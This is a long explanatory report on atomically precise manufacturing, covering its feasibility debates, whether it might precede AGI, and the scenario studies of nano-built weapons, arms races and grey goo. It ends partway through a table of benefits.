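# Could atomically precise manufacturing arrive before AGI and be a catastrophic risk of its own?

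## What atomically precise manufacturing is and why its timing matters

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for making large, useful products with nanoscale machines that guide molecules into exact positions, so that each chemical bond forms where the design specifies. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of a few atoms. Nobody has built an APM system. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) warns that APM may not be feasible, but that its effects on society could be dramatic if it is.

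The proposal centres on the nanofactory, a programmable machine, desktop-sized or larger, that would turn a data file into an object much as a 3D printer does. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who originated the idea, described it in conversations that informed Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a grant-maker's survey of the subject. The machine would take in a cheap feedstock of small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Arrays of nanoscale devices would each catch a molecule, and tiny motors and gearboxes would carry it to the growing workpiece and hold its reactive end against a chosen spot until it bonded. Larger assembly machines would join the small pieces into bigger parts, and so on up to a finished product. A nanofactory could also make the parts of another nanofactory, and most of the hopes and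 fears about APM stem from this ability.

Mechanosynthesis means forming or breaking chosen bonds by mechanically moving the reacting parts into place. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a flask drift about and react when they happen to collide. Chemists often get atomically exact products this way, but they cannot control where each atom goes in something as large and irregular as an engine.

Cells come closer, because their protein-building machines, ribosomes, join amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, took this as proof that a nanomachine can follow a program and build complex molecules, which is fair. But ribosomes make flexible chains in water, and nature has no example of stiff machinery making goods by the kilogram in a vacuum.

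### The other things called nanotechnology

Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology has little to do with APM. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme that coordinates research in the area, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where unusual effects appear. This definition covers carbon nanotubes, thin coatings, fine particles and the features on a computer chip. It also covers tools that may help develop APM, such as the scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface with a very fine probe and can move single atoms on it.

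Open Philanthropy doesn't count nanomaterials or microscopes as APM because neither allows programmable manufacture of large structures. Chips come closer to qualifying, since a design file determines their layout. But chip factories shine patterned light on silicon and add or remove whole layers, a process that doesn't control the position of individual atoms within each feature.

The difference between the two meanings of nanotechnology matters when assessing the risks. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments that APM and the older, related concept of molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but knew of no such arguments about other kinds of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology budgets are also a poor guide to work on APM. The US government gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion for 2015, when there was no focused research effort aimed at APM.

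### From Feynman to the nanofactory

Histories of atomically precise manufacturing usually start with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959. Much of it was about miniaturisation. Feynman imagined mechanical hands a quarter the size of ordinary ones, which would make hands a quarter of their own size, and so on. The number of hands would multiply by ten at each stage, until a billion tiny factories were drilling and stamping parts at once. Late in the talk, he asked what would happen if people could "arrange the atoms one by one the way we want them". He thought the laws of physics allowed this, so long as the arrangement was chemically stable. But he guessed that by the time physicists could do it, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything by their own methods, which would make the physicists' method useless.

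In a journal paper, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler proposed that people first learn to design proteins and then use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) divides technology into two styles. Bulk technology, which runs from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in what he called "unruly herds". Even the transistors of 1986 held trillions of atoms each. Molecular technology, which he also called "nanotechnology", would handle atoms and molecules individually.

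The central device in Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* was the assembler, a microscopic, mobile machine that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern, including another assembler. This older, looser vision is usually called molecular nanotechnology, though it was not quite as loose as critics supposed. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle point out in their 2004 book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" appears only in a section heading of *Engines*, and that Drexler wrote in the same book that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

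Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), analysed desktop-scale manufacturing systems instead of free-moving assemblers. Its calculations are still the main theoretical case for APM. In 2006, Drexler wrote that the replicating assemblers of his first book would have been needlessly complex and inefficient, and that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines. He expected a 10-kilogram nanofactory to make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less.

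By then, films and video games had taken up Drexler's earlier picture as the self-copying "nanobot" that consumes the living world to make more of itself, a scenario called grey goo. Meanwhile, researchers who worked on coatings and particles had found that calling their work nanotechnology attracted much more interest, and they did not want to answer for fears about nanobots. According to Drexler, himself an aggrieved party, molecular manufacturing (an older term for APM) became taboo in the United States for a decade.

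### How much APM would be dangerous

A ribosome and a factory that prints factories both fit a broad description of APM, so a claim that APM is possible, or that it is dangerous, means little until someone says how much of it they have in mind. Ben Snodin, who studied the subject at the research group Rethink Priorities, separates three levels:

- Core APM is any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Ribosomes qualify, so core APM is certainly possible.
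- Complex APM is a far more intricate system of very stiff parts that works in a vacuum and performs many operations per second. It feeds progressively larger assembly machines, so that products range from nanometres to metres across. The machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise.
- Consequential APM is complex APM that makes a wide range of very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery turning out a kilogram of product in three days or less.

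Only consequential APM carries the catastrophic risk. A complex system that took a year and several million dollars to make a gram of diamond gears would be a scientific triumph but not a threat. People worry about cheap, fast production from a very small industrial base that can grow. If a machine that just meets Snodin's threshold spent its whole output on copies of itself, the stock would double every three days. One kilogram would become about a tonne in a month (ten doublings) and about a million tonnes in three months (thirty doublings). This assumes that feedstock and energy keep up, which is a big assumption at that scale. Snodin's threshold is well below what Drexler hoped for, since *Nanosystems* describes production systems that double in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

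The exact thresholds are a convention, and a system that missed them by a factor of two would alarm the same people. A dangerous technology would not have to follow Drexler's blueprint either. It might rely less on stiff parts or mechanical positioning and still make the same things at the same price. Snodin calls this wider class "advanced nanotechnology". 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites his forecast for that class, not for APM proper, which is easy to miss when comparing numbers.

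### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how assembler-based nanotechnology would affect military strategy, but hardly anyone noticed. A group of AI researchers coined it again independently around 2002 and learned of Gubrud's use about three years later. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, recounts this history.

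The term AGI served to contrast machines of broad ability with the narrow programs of the time, each of which could do only one task, such as filtering spam or reading postcodes. Definitions have since multiplied, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who thinks the term has outlived its use, lists half a dozen. One of OpenAI's requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently a system acquires skills outside its training data. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. In 2025 they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%.

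The AI of late 2026 already meets parts of some of these definitions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Those results include scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% through a standard interface and 99.9% through one that preserved its reasoning between requests. However, according to Huxiu, Astra can work alone on tasks of about 12 hours only with a 50% success rate, and an 80% success rate limits it to tasks of about 70 minutes. Specialists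 disagree about whether such systems are AGI. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes a Google vice president who dates AGI to the first large language models and a pioneer of the field who thinks today's machines do not yet qualify.

In this report, AGI means AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including running research, because what matters for APM is whether AI can do the science. Under a looser definition, AGI could be said to have arrived in September 2026, before APM, but that wouldn't show whether AI can do this research. The systems of late 2026 still fall short of the stricter standard, though the gap may not last. Some forecasts use a related term, transformative AI, for AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

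### Why the order matters

If a dangerous technology is going to arrive before AGI, people may want an AI that can guard against it sooner than they otherwise would, and may accept some extra risk from AI to get it. That reason for hurry disappears if AGI is going to arrive first. APM could also yield much more powerful computers, which 80,000 Hours lists among the ways it might add to the risks from AI. *Nanotech and AI*, a post from Foresight Institute, a nonprofit devoted to the field, describes which technology will come first as a perennial question that had come up at the institute's meetings since its first conference twenty years before.

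The same post raises the question of whether the two technologies are independent at all. That depends on who, or what, does the research, and there are three cases to keep apart:

- APM from human research alone. Chemists, physicists and engineers get there with no important help from AI. This is already becoming a thought experiment, since AI now predicts how proteins fold, but it remains the baseline for judging how much AI adds.
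- APM hastened by AI short of AGI. People still run the research, while AI systems design molecules, speed up simulations or operate instruments.
- APM invented by AGI. Machines that can run research on their own work out how to build it.

The standalone risk of APM is the chance that it causes a catastrophe before AGI exists. APM invented by AGI could still do terrible harm, but that harm would count as part of the risk from AGI. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that automating scientific research would be transformative in itself, and that work done now on APM might no longer be relevant by then.

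APM can be a standalone risk whether it comes from human research alone or is sped up by AI, but it is independent of AI progress only in the first case. If AI speeds up APM, faster AI progress also makes APM arrive sooner, so racing to reach AGI before APM is partly self-defeating.

The standalone risk is a product of two probabilities:

standalone risk = P(consequential APM arrives before AGI) × P(it causes a catastrophe before AGI arrives, given that it came first)

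The risk therefore can't exceed the probability that APM arrives before AGI, however frightening the weapons. It also depends on the length of the gap, since arriving thirty years before AGI leaves more time for an APM catastrophe than arriving one year before.

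## What theory says about whether it can be built

APM could pose a risk of its own only if the laws of physics allow it. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler argues that they do. Seven of the book's chapters cover physical principles, including thermal motion, errors, energy loss and chemical reactions, and later chapters cover bearings, motors and complete factories.

Drexler (2013), in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, calls his method exploratory engineering. He uses only textbook science and chooses parts that a computer can model reliably, whether or not anyone can make them yet. That is why the parts are so stiff. A protein's shape depends on a fine balance of weak forces, so a small error in a simulation can give the wrong answer, while a slightly inaccurate model of a block of diamond still predicts its shape correctly. Drexler acknowledges that such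 stiff structures will be among the hardest to synthesise.

### From feedstock to finished part

A nanofactory must first sort its raw material. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises how this would work in a minimal system from Drexler's book. Feedstock molecules float in a liquid outside the machine. One end of each molecule can become reactive, and the other end is a "handle" of several dozen atoms. Receptors bind handles of the right shape, turn to face the interior and release the molecules into an enclosure full of inert helium.

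Moving parts then carry each molecule by its handle while the machinery makes the inert end highly reactive. This would not work in a flask, because the molecule would react with the first thing it touched.

The next step is to form the bond. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, shows a reaction that Drexler proposed for adding carbon. A tool lowers a reactive carbon fragment onto a strained double bond, where the fragment inserts itself without an energy barrier. The tool then twists 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon behind. The machine also has to pump out the spent handles, which take up more room than the product.

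Holding the molecules in place has two advantages over mixing them in a flask. A dissolved reagent tends to react with the most reactive part of a molecule, whereas a machine can press the reagent against just one of two identical sites. The machine can also keep the reactants lined up while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, so a microsecond-long step would allow about a million attempts at the reaction.

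### Thermal noise and errors

All this depends on the tool being where the design puts it, and at room temperature nothing that small keeps still. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the classical formula for how far heat shakes a part from its intended position:

positional spread = √(kT / stiffness)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and the stiffness is the force needed to push the part aside by a given distance. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre then has a spread of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, or 0.02 nanometres. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, more than seven times the spread.

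But a factory would repeat each operation a huge number of times, so rare large deviations matter more than typical ones. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the arm will stray by eight times the spread (about 0.16 nanometres, roughly a bond length) about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Drexler wants an energy barrier of more than 50 kT between the right position and any wrong one. For this arm, that means displacements of up to 0.2 nanometres must be harmless.

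According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's book gives an expected error rate of one per 10¹⁵ operations for mature systems and a tolerable rate of one per 10⁸ for the minimal system. The higher rate makes sense for the minimal system because it contains only about 20 million atoms. At one operation per atom, a copy would have about an 82% chance of containing no errors. A kilogram of product would contain about 5 × 10¹⁷ errors at the higher rate and 50 billion at the lower one, which is one misplaced atom in a million billion.

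### How many machines it would take

According to Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* describes a system that assembles a 1-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, using devices that each perform more than a million operations per second.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device that placed a million atoms per second would need more than a trillion years to place them all. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices working in parallel.

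If each machine were the size of the minimal system, about 100 nanometres across, 5 × 10¹⁵ of them would fit in a teaspoon. This estimate leaves out the pipes, power supply and larger assembly machines. The minimal system is also far slower than the machines assumed here, at about 200 operations per second, and would take about a day to build something as complex as itself. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler described a faster arrangement, in which a conveyor carries molecules one nanometre apart at 10 centimetres per second. Each device would then perform 100 million reactions per second, and 50 trillion devices would be enough.

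Such speeds are more plausible than they seem. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, finishes each stroke in a millionth of the time, so a kilogram of tiny machinery can handle far more material per hour than a kilogram of large machinery. It is doubtful whether trillions of devices would all keep working at that pace without jamming, overheating or falling apart.

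### Smalley's fingers

The best-known attack on APM came from Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held.

Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms within each molecule stay together because they are already bonded. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letters that followed, with an introduction by Baum. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that enzymes work only in water. He pointed out that biology can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or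 copper. He asked Drexler to describe any kind of enzyme chemistry he had in mind that worked without water.

Smalley's argument about water was a poor one. Industrial chemists already grow diamond and semiconductors from vapour, without water. Even in biology, the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment, as the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of US nanotechnology research, points out. Drexler wrote in a 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim about water.

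Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Drexler had said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose another target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "a very, very short list".

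Later critics of APM found Smalley's case unconvincing as a whole. The British physicist Richard Jones, himself a sceptic, concluded in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (2004) that Smalley had not decisively refuted molecular nanotechnology (MNT). In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, said that Smalley had made other important criticisms but had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis.

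The short list of reactions still seems like the right point to challenge, though a short list might be enough. Ribosomes build every protein in nature by forming the same type of bond over and over. A nanofactory would need reactions that add atoms to a stiff part and others that reload the tools, and all of them would have to work almost every time. Only experiments can show whether such a set of reactions exists.

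### Jones on stability, wobble and friction

Jones's objections are harder to dismiss because he aimed them at the machinery in *Nanosystems*. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he described what happens to a small machine in water at ordinary temperatures. Water molecules constantly hit it, its parts flex, and strong surface forces make it stick to the first thing it touches. Gears and pistons have to work against these effects, while cells use them, since their components drift until they meet and then stick together.

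Many of these objections apply more to a robot submarine in the bloodstream than to a nanofactory, whose working parts would never touch water. But parts still vibrate in a vacuum, and clean surfaces can still stick together. Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* restates his doubts as research questions about the factory itself.

One question is whether the parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a surface have fewer neighbours than atoms inside a solid, so they often rearrange themselves. Experiments have found that some small diamond clusters are most stable with a coating of graphite-like carbon. Tiny gears are nearly all surface, and many of the published designs also have strained bonds. A layer of hydrogen can tie up the spare bonds, and the National Research Council describes silicon surfaces that hydrogen protects at room temperature and above. A part could also survive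 in a shape that isn't the most stable one if the energy barrier to rearrangement is high enough. Jones expected compact lumps to keep their shape better than elaborate parts, which would be a problem for designs that need gears.

He accepted that Drexler's framework for thermal noise is correct, but objected that the book applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of a single positioning arm, when the supports of a real machine would wobble too. If the arm from the earlier example stood on a mounting only as stiff as itself, the combined stiffness would be half that of the arm alone. The spread would grow only from 0.02 to 0.03 nanometres, but the chance of straying by 0.16 nanometres would rise from about one in 10¹⁵ to about one in 65 million. A designer can add stiffness to compensate, but the thermal noise calculation has to cover the whole machine.

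Friction may be the most serious of these problems. Drexler expects very little of it between smooth, stiff surfaces, and Jones agreed that clean diamond is slippery by everyday standards. But where Jones could compare the book's friction estimates with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Even small losses matter at the power densities the book describes. Its electric motors convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, so a cubic centimetre packed with them would convert a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The book's cooling system can remove roughly 100,000 watts from the same volume, so losing 0.01% of the power as heat would use up all of its capacity. A real factory would presumably have far fewer motors, but heat would still limit its speed, and hotter parts are also more likely to rearrange.

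Jones also noted that the motor exists only in outline. It needs two conductors with different electrical properties, separated by a gap so precise that thermal motion could disturb it, and nobody had specified the materials.

The system must also take in feedstock while keeping out water and oxygen, which would damage the machinery. Drexler cites the pumps in cell membranes as a precedent, but those are flexible and let some of the wrong molecules through. His designs therefore use several receptors in a row. If each stage let through one wrong molecule in a thousand, three independent stages would let through one in a billion. The minimal system also has sacrificial surfaces to capture stray molecules. These ideas are sensible, but Jones wanted to see a pump design that specified every atom.

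Jones wrote in the comments under his post that, as a referee, he would recommend rejecting a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He would instead offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

### Which materials would work

Moriarty mainly doubts that APM would work with a wide range of materials. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that APM was probably feasible in principle for a relatively narrow subset of materials, but that the engineering challenges were very substantial. He thought silicon was more promising than diamond-like materials because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. He could not see why proponents thought the method would extend to nearly every element.

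Drexler's claims are narrower than that. He lists materials including diamond, graphene, silicon, aluminium oxide and some metals, and says each input would need its own specialised machinery. A reply to Jones in Foresight Institute's *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues* also concedes that early systems would be very constrained.

A limited range of materials matters most to the risk of catastrophe if it stops a nanofactory from copying itself. A process that can make only silicon can't copy a machine that contains anything else, and the motor alone requires two different conductors. Such a process might still make valuable products, but its owner would have to get the missing parts some other way, so the stock of machines could not double every few hours from cheap feedstock alone.

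### What the official reviews concluded

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and two official bodies looked at the question briefly soon afterwards. In 2004, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology that dismissed the idea. Its contributors had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in them from mainstream science or industry. The report is weak evidence against nanofactories. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of it deal with the subject. Those pages cite the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote and the opinion of one Harvard chemist, and they seem to be about the older idea of free-moving assemblers.

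Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. The council's committee chose to consider more complex manufacturing systems as well. It wrote that such systems would need very low error rates, very high speeds and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. It acknowledged that Drexler had used accepted science to make technical arguments that all three were possible, and it named no specific flaw in those arguments.

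But the committee would not rely on them either. It said that the range of reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies that such systems could eventually attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Many of the key ideas had never been demonstrated experimentally. Drexler has since mentioned, correctly, that the National Academy reviewed his analysis, but the review did not endorse it.

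The committee compared his work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket and with studies of space elevators. The first satellite went up 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

### What the calculations leave open

Most informed critics accept that APM breaks no known physical law. Jones said so in 2004, though he also called Drexler's approach the least likely to deliver results. The calculations give good reason to think that a machine could carry out a reaction quickly and accurately, provided the reaction works as modelled and the tool is stiff enough. The case that a complete factory would work is weaker, because much of the factory has only been sketched.

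They also don't provide a way to build the first one. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that showing a structure would be stable does not tell anyone how to make it. Drexler's preferred route starts with flexible molecular machines in water and gradually replaces the water's functions with machinery. An early version might control where a molecule goes but rely on random motion to orient it correctly. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones called it completely unclear how anyone would get from flexible machines to rigid ones, but he couldn't rule it out on specific technical grounds.

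Cost is just as uncertain. Drexler guesses that a nanofactory would use perhaps five or ten times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires, and the feedstock would be cheap. But Jones pointed out that the price of a transistor covers the cost of developing it as well as the materials, and he expected the same of a nanofactory's products. We can't determine from physics whether those products would cost less than $1,000 per kilogram.

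Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* says that timetables for APM "can't be calculated from the laws of nature". MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* argues that APM is possible, but it also gives a precedent for a long delay. Engineers knew the basic idea of the electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a programmable mechanical computer followed within a few years, but the first computers built from relays appeared about a century later.

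## What scenario studies say about the harm it could do

APM doesn't exist, so all the evidence about its dangers is argument. People assume that nanofactories would work roughly as Drexler describes, then reason about what governments, terrorists or hobbyists would do with them.

The arguments also come from a small group of people, so agreement between these documents isn't independent confirmation. Chris Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wrote one of the fullest treatments with Mike Treder, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He also wrote the best-known paper on grey goo with Drexler, and was one of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed.

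### Weapons made by states

The main concern is a factory that can make complete weapons, and more factories, from cheap feedstock. Phoenix estimated that a primitive nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, comparable to refining aluminium. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to make a one-kilogram drone would cost about $20.

Phoenix and Treder imagine an uncrewed aircraft carrying thousands of smaller ones, some lighter than a gram, which scatter on release and find their targets by sight. This cargo makes up 95% of the larger aircraft's dry weight. They thought a single briefcase of weapons could plausibly kill a large percentage of the unprotected people in a stadium, though they knew of no detailed study of nano-built weapons. New designs would also come faster, because a prototype would cost no more than a production copy and would be ready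 within hours. They expected software to be the slow part, since pasting a motor into a design file is much easier than making a robot use it well, but that obstacle looks smaller now than it did in 2008.

Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying military products would include new drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and is one of the hardest steps in making a bomb. APM could make the centrifuges easy to produce, but it couldn't supply the uranium, because a nanofactory rearranges atoms and can't turn one element into another.

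In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix also raised the possibility of mosquito-like machines that deliver a poison and objects that change a local climate by concentrating sunlight.

Drones and poison mosquitoes could kill a great many people, but they seem unlikely to end civilisation by themselves. A war would probably do that only if it involved mass-produced nuclear or biological weapons, or ended with a winner that nobody could ever remove from power.

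### Arms races and first strikes

Phoenix and Treder doubted that fear of mutual destruction, which helped keep the Cold War from becoming a world war, would work as well with nano-built weapons. The Cold War had two main players, but many countries could join a race to build these weapons. Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track, while a "starter" nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum. The balance of power could also shift so quickly that a country might attack to stop it shifting further. An aggressor might lose less in a war, with robots doing the fighting and nanofactories rebuilding afterwards.

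Exponential growth makes a short lead very valuable. At Snodin's threshold, where the number of factories doubles every three days, a country that starts a month before its rival will have about a thousand times as many until it runs short of feedstock, energy or space.

Phoenix and Treder thought that a lead of a few months could be decisive. They reasoned that if everyone expects the leader to disarm its rivals by force, a country that gets the technology and hasn't been attacked can infer that it is first, and so has a strong reason to strike immediately. The outcome could be a catastrophic war or a world dictatorship, which they ranked as the two greatest near-term threats from APM. They counted permanent subjugation as a terminal catastrophe even if the regime killed nobody.

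The argument depends on one side having a big lead and knowing it. Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that development would be too even for any side to have such a lead. Umbrello and Baum doubt that there would be an arms race, because only 10 of about 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two ran an open-ended race. But cost and difficulty presumably stopped some of the other countries, and APM would reduce both.

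They also argue that APM could make war less dangerous. Most armies want precise weapons that do little damage beyond the target, but these are expensive. If APM made them cheap, countries might be able to deter attacks without nuclear weapons, and so without the risk of nuclear winter, in which smoke from a nuclear war blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Umbrello and Baum thought this benefit could be as large as the benefit for climate change. The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, which are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them.

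The hope that better conventional weapons would help nuclear disarmament is reasonable but not strong. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that governments would use precise weapons more readily. A shortage of good conventional weapons is also only one reason that countries keep nuclear ones. The American policy they cite as a sign of progress dates from 2010, and disarmament has stalled since.

### The same power in the hands of small groups

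A terrorist group could use APM without developing it if it had one unrestricted nanofactory and some design files. Because the machine is fully automatic, a user without manufacturing skill could make any weapon it can build, and could make a large weapon by first making a larger factory.

According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler's answer is to design nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, and no weapons. This might work well for machines sold to the public. But the restriction has to hold on every machine, because anyone who broke it on one could use that machine to make unrestricted copies.

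Defenders would have APM too. Umbrello and Baum expect cheap sensors to make small arsenals easier to find, and they suggest that good enough surveillance might discourage terrorists from trying. Phoenix, however, thought attack would be much easier than defence, given the number and variety of possible weapons. He took some comfort from biotechnology, where people have not pursued many dangerous possibilities, and from petrol, which is highly flammable but never became a major threat as a weapon.

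A stadium massacre would be horrific, but civilisation would survive it. A small group could threaten civilisation only with something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered disease, or if it had enough time to build a very large arsenal unnoticed. Umbrello and Baum expect the military effects of APM to be good on balance, mainly because few groups want to destroy the world. That is less reassuring if the machines are common, because a single group might then be enough to do it.

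### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned of artificial "plants" that would crowd out real ones, and of omnivorous "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He thought a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was a first attempt to quantify the danger.

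One scenario starts with a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds, around ten times faster than the fastest bacteria. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. If nothing slowed the replicators down, the descendants of a single machine could convert all of it into more replicators in about two hours.

Self-replicating nanomachines would take time to spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second, they would need about a month to cover the planet from one starting point, although an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes. A shortage of materials might also slow them down. The nanomachine designs of the time used so much sulphur that copying could take up to 41 times longer because the machines would have to collect it.

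Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that this kind of chemistry gives off about 100 megajoules per kilogram. For the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. Released over 20 months, this heat would equal about 6% of the sunlight reaching the ground and would warm the Earth by about 4°C. Freitas took this as roughly the least warming that climate scientists would notice at once.

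Goo that replicated faster would give off heat faster. Even if it heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, its last doubling would take about 12 days. Drexler has suggested that ideal chemistry might waste only a thousandth as much energy, which would cut that doubling to about 1,000 seconds, but nobody had a design that efficient.

Gray goo that replicated more slowly could avoid being detected by its heat. To destroy the biosphere, it would have to consume biomass faster than the biosphere regrows, which means removing somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of all biomass per year. People could still detect it by sampling soil, sea and air.

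Freitas concluded that, in every scenario he examined, vigilant monitoring would detect the replicators early enough for a defence, but this is true only if the defence already exists. His most alarming case is an airborne, solar-powered replicator that builds itself from the gases in the air and isn't subject to the 20-month limit. In theory, its descendants could cover the sky in two days. Instruments that detected a 1% loss of sunlight would give only three and a half hours' warning, although better dust monitors might detect the replicators sooner.

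His remedy was a fleet of robots, launched in 88-kilogram batches from a million sites, that would drag fine nets through the whole atmosphere in about a day. A world that hadn't built the fleet in advance would be in serious danger.

### Why specialists came to fear weapons more

Freitas already thought that grey goo was very unlikely to arise by accident. Phoenix and Drexler argued the same in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), on the grounds that manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

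A malfunction would not turn a nanofactory into grey goo, even though one nanofactory can make another. Goo would have to move around, find raw material in the wild, turn it into feedstock and power, and carry a computer holding its own blueprint. A nanofactory has almost none of the equipment for this, since it stays where it is and depends on a supply of prepared feedstock.

Somebody could still build grey goo on purpose. Phoenix and Treder saw no commercial and no significant military value in it, but they could imagine irresponsible hobbyists, apocalyptic sects or blackmailers trying. Phoenix thinks someone will probably try eventually. Cleaning up an outbreak would probably be impossible with the technology of 2008, and might be impossible even with APM.

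Weapons rank above grey goo as a danger because they are easier to make, governments want them, and they would come first. All the specialists who discussed goo with Open Philanthropy, including the sceptic Richard Jones, treated it as a distant or secondary danger. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a mailing-list reply to Freitas's paper, argues that nano-built weapons such as diamond-hard jet fighters would likely matter first, followed by mass launches of nuclear weapons, and that humanity would have to survive both before anyone could attack the biosphere with replicators.

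If goo is possible, it is the harm that could most clearly end civilisation or human life. Freitas therefore wanted research on countermeasures, infrared satellites to look for hot spots, and an immediate moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He did not want to ban molecular nanotechnology. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a ban would fail, and would mainly hold back the responsible groups most likely to build defences.

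### The benefits on the other side

Umbrello and Baum tried to add up the effects of APM across six sectors, with a seventh term for anything they had missed. They did not put numbers on any of them.

| Sector | How APM could help | How it could harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Cheap goods and medicine | Lost jobs, greater inequality | Positive, modest to moderate |
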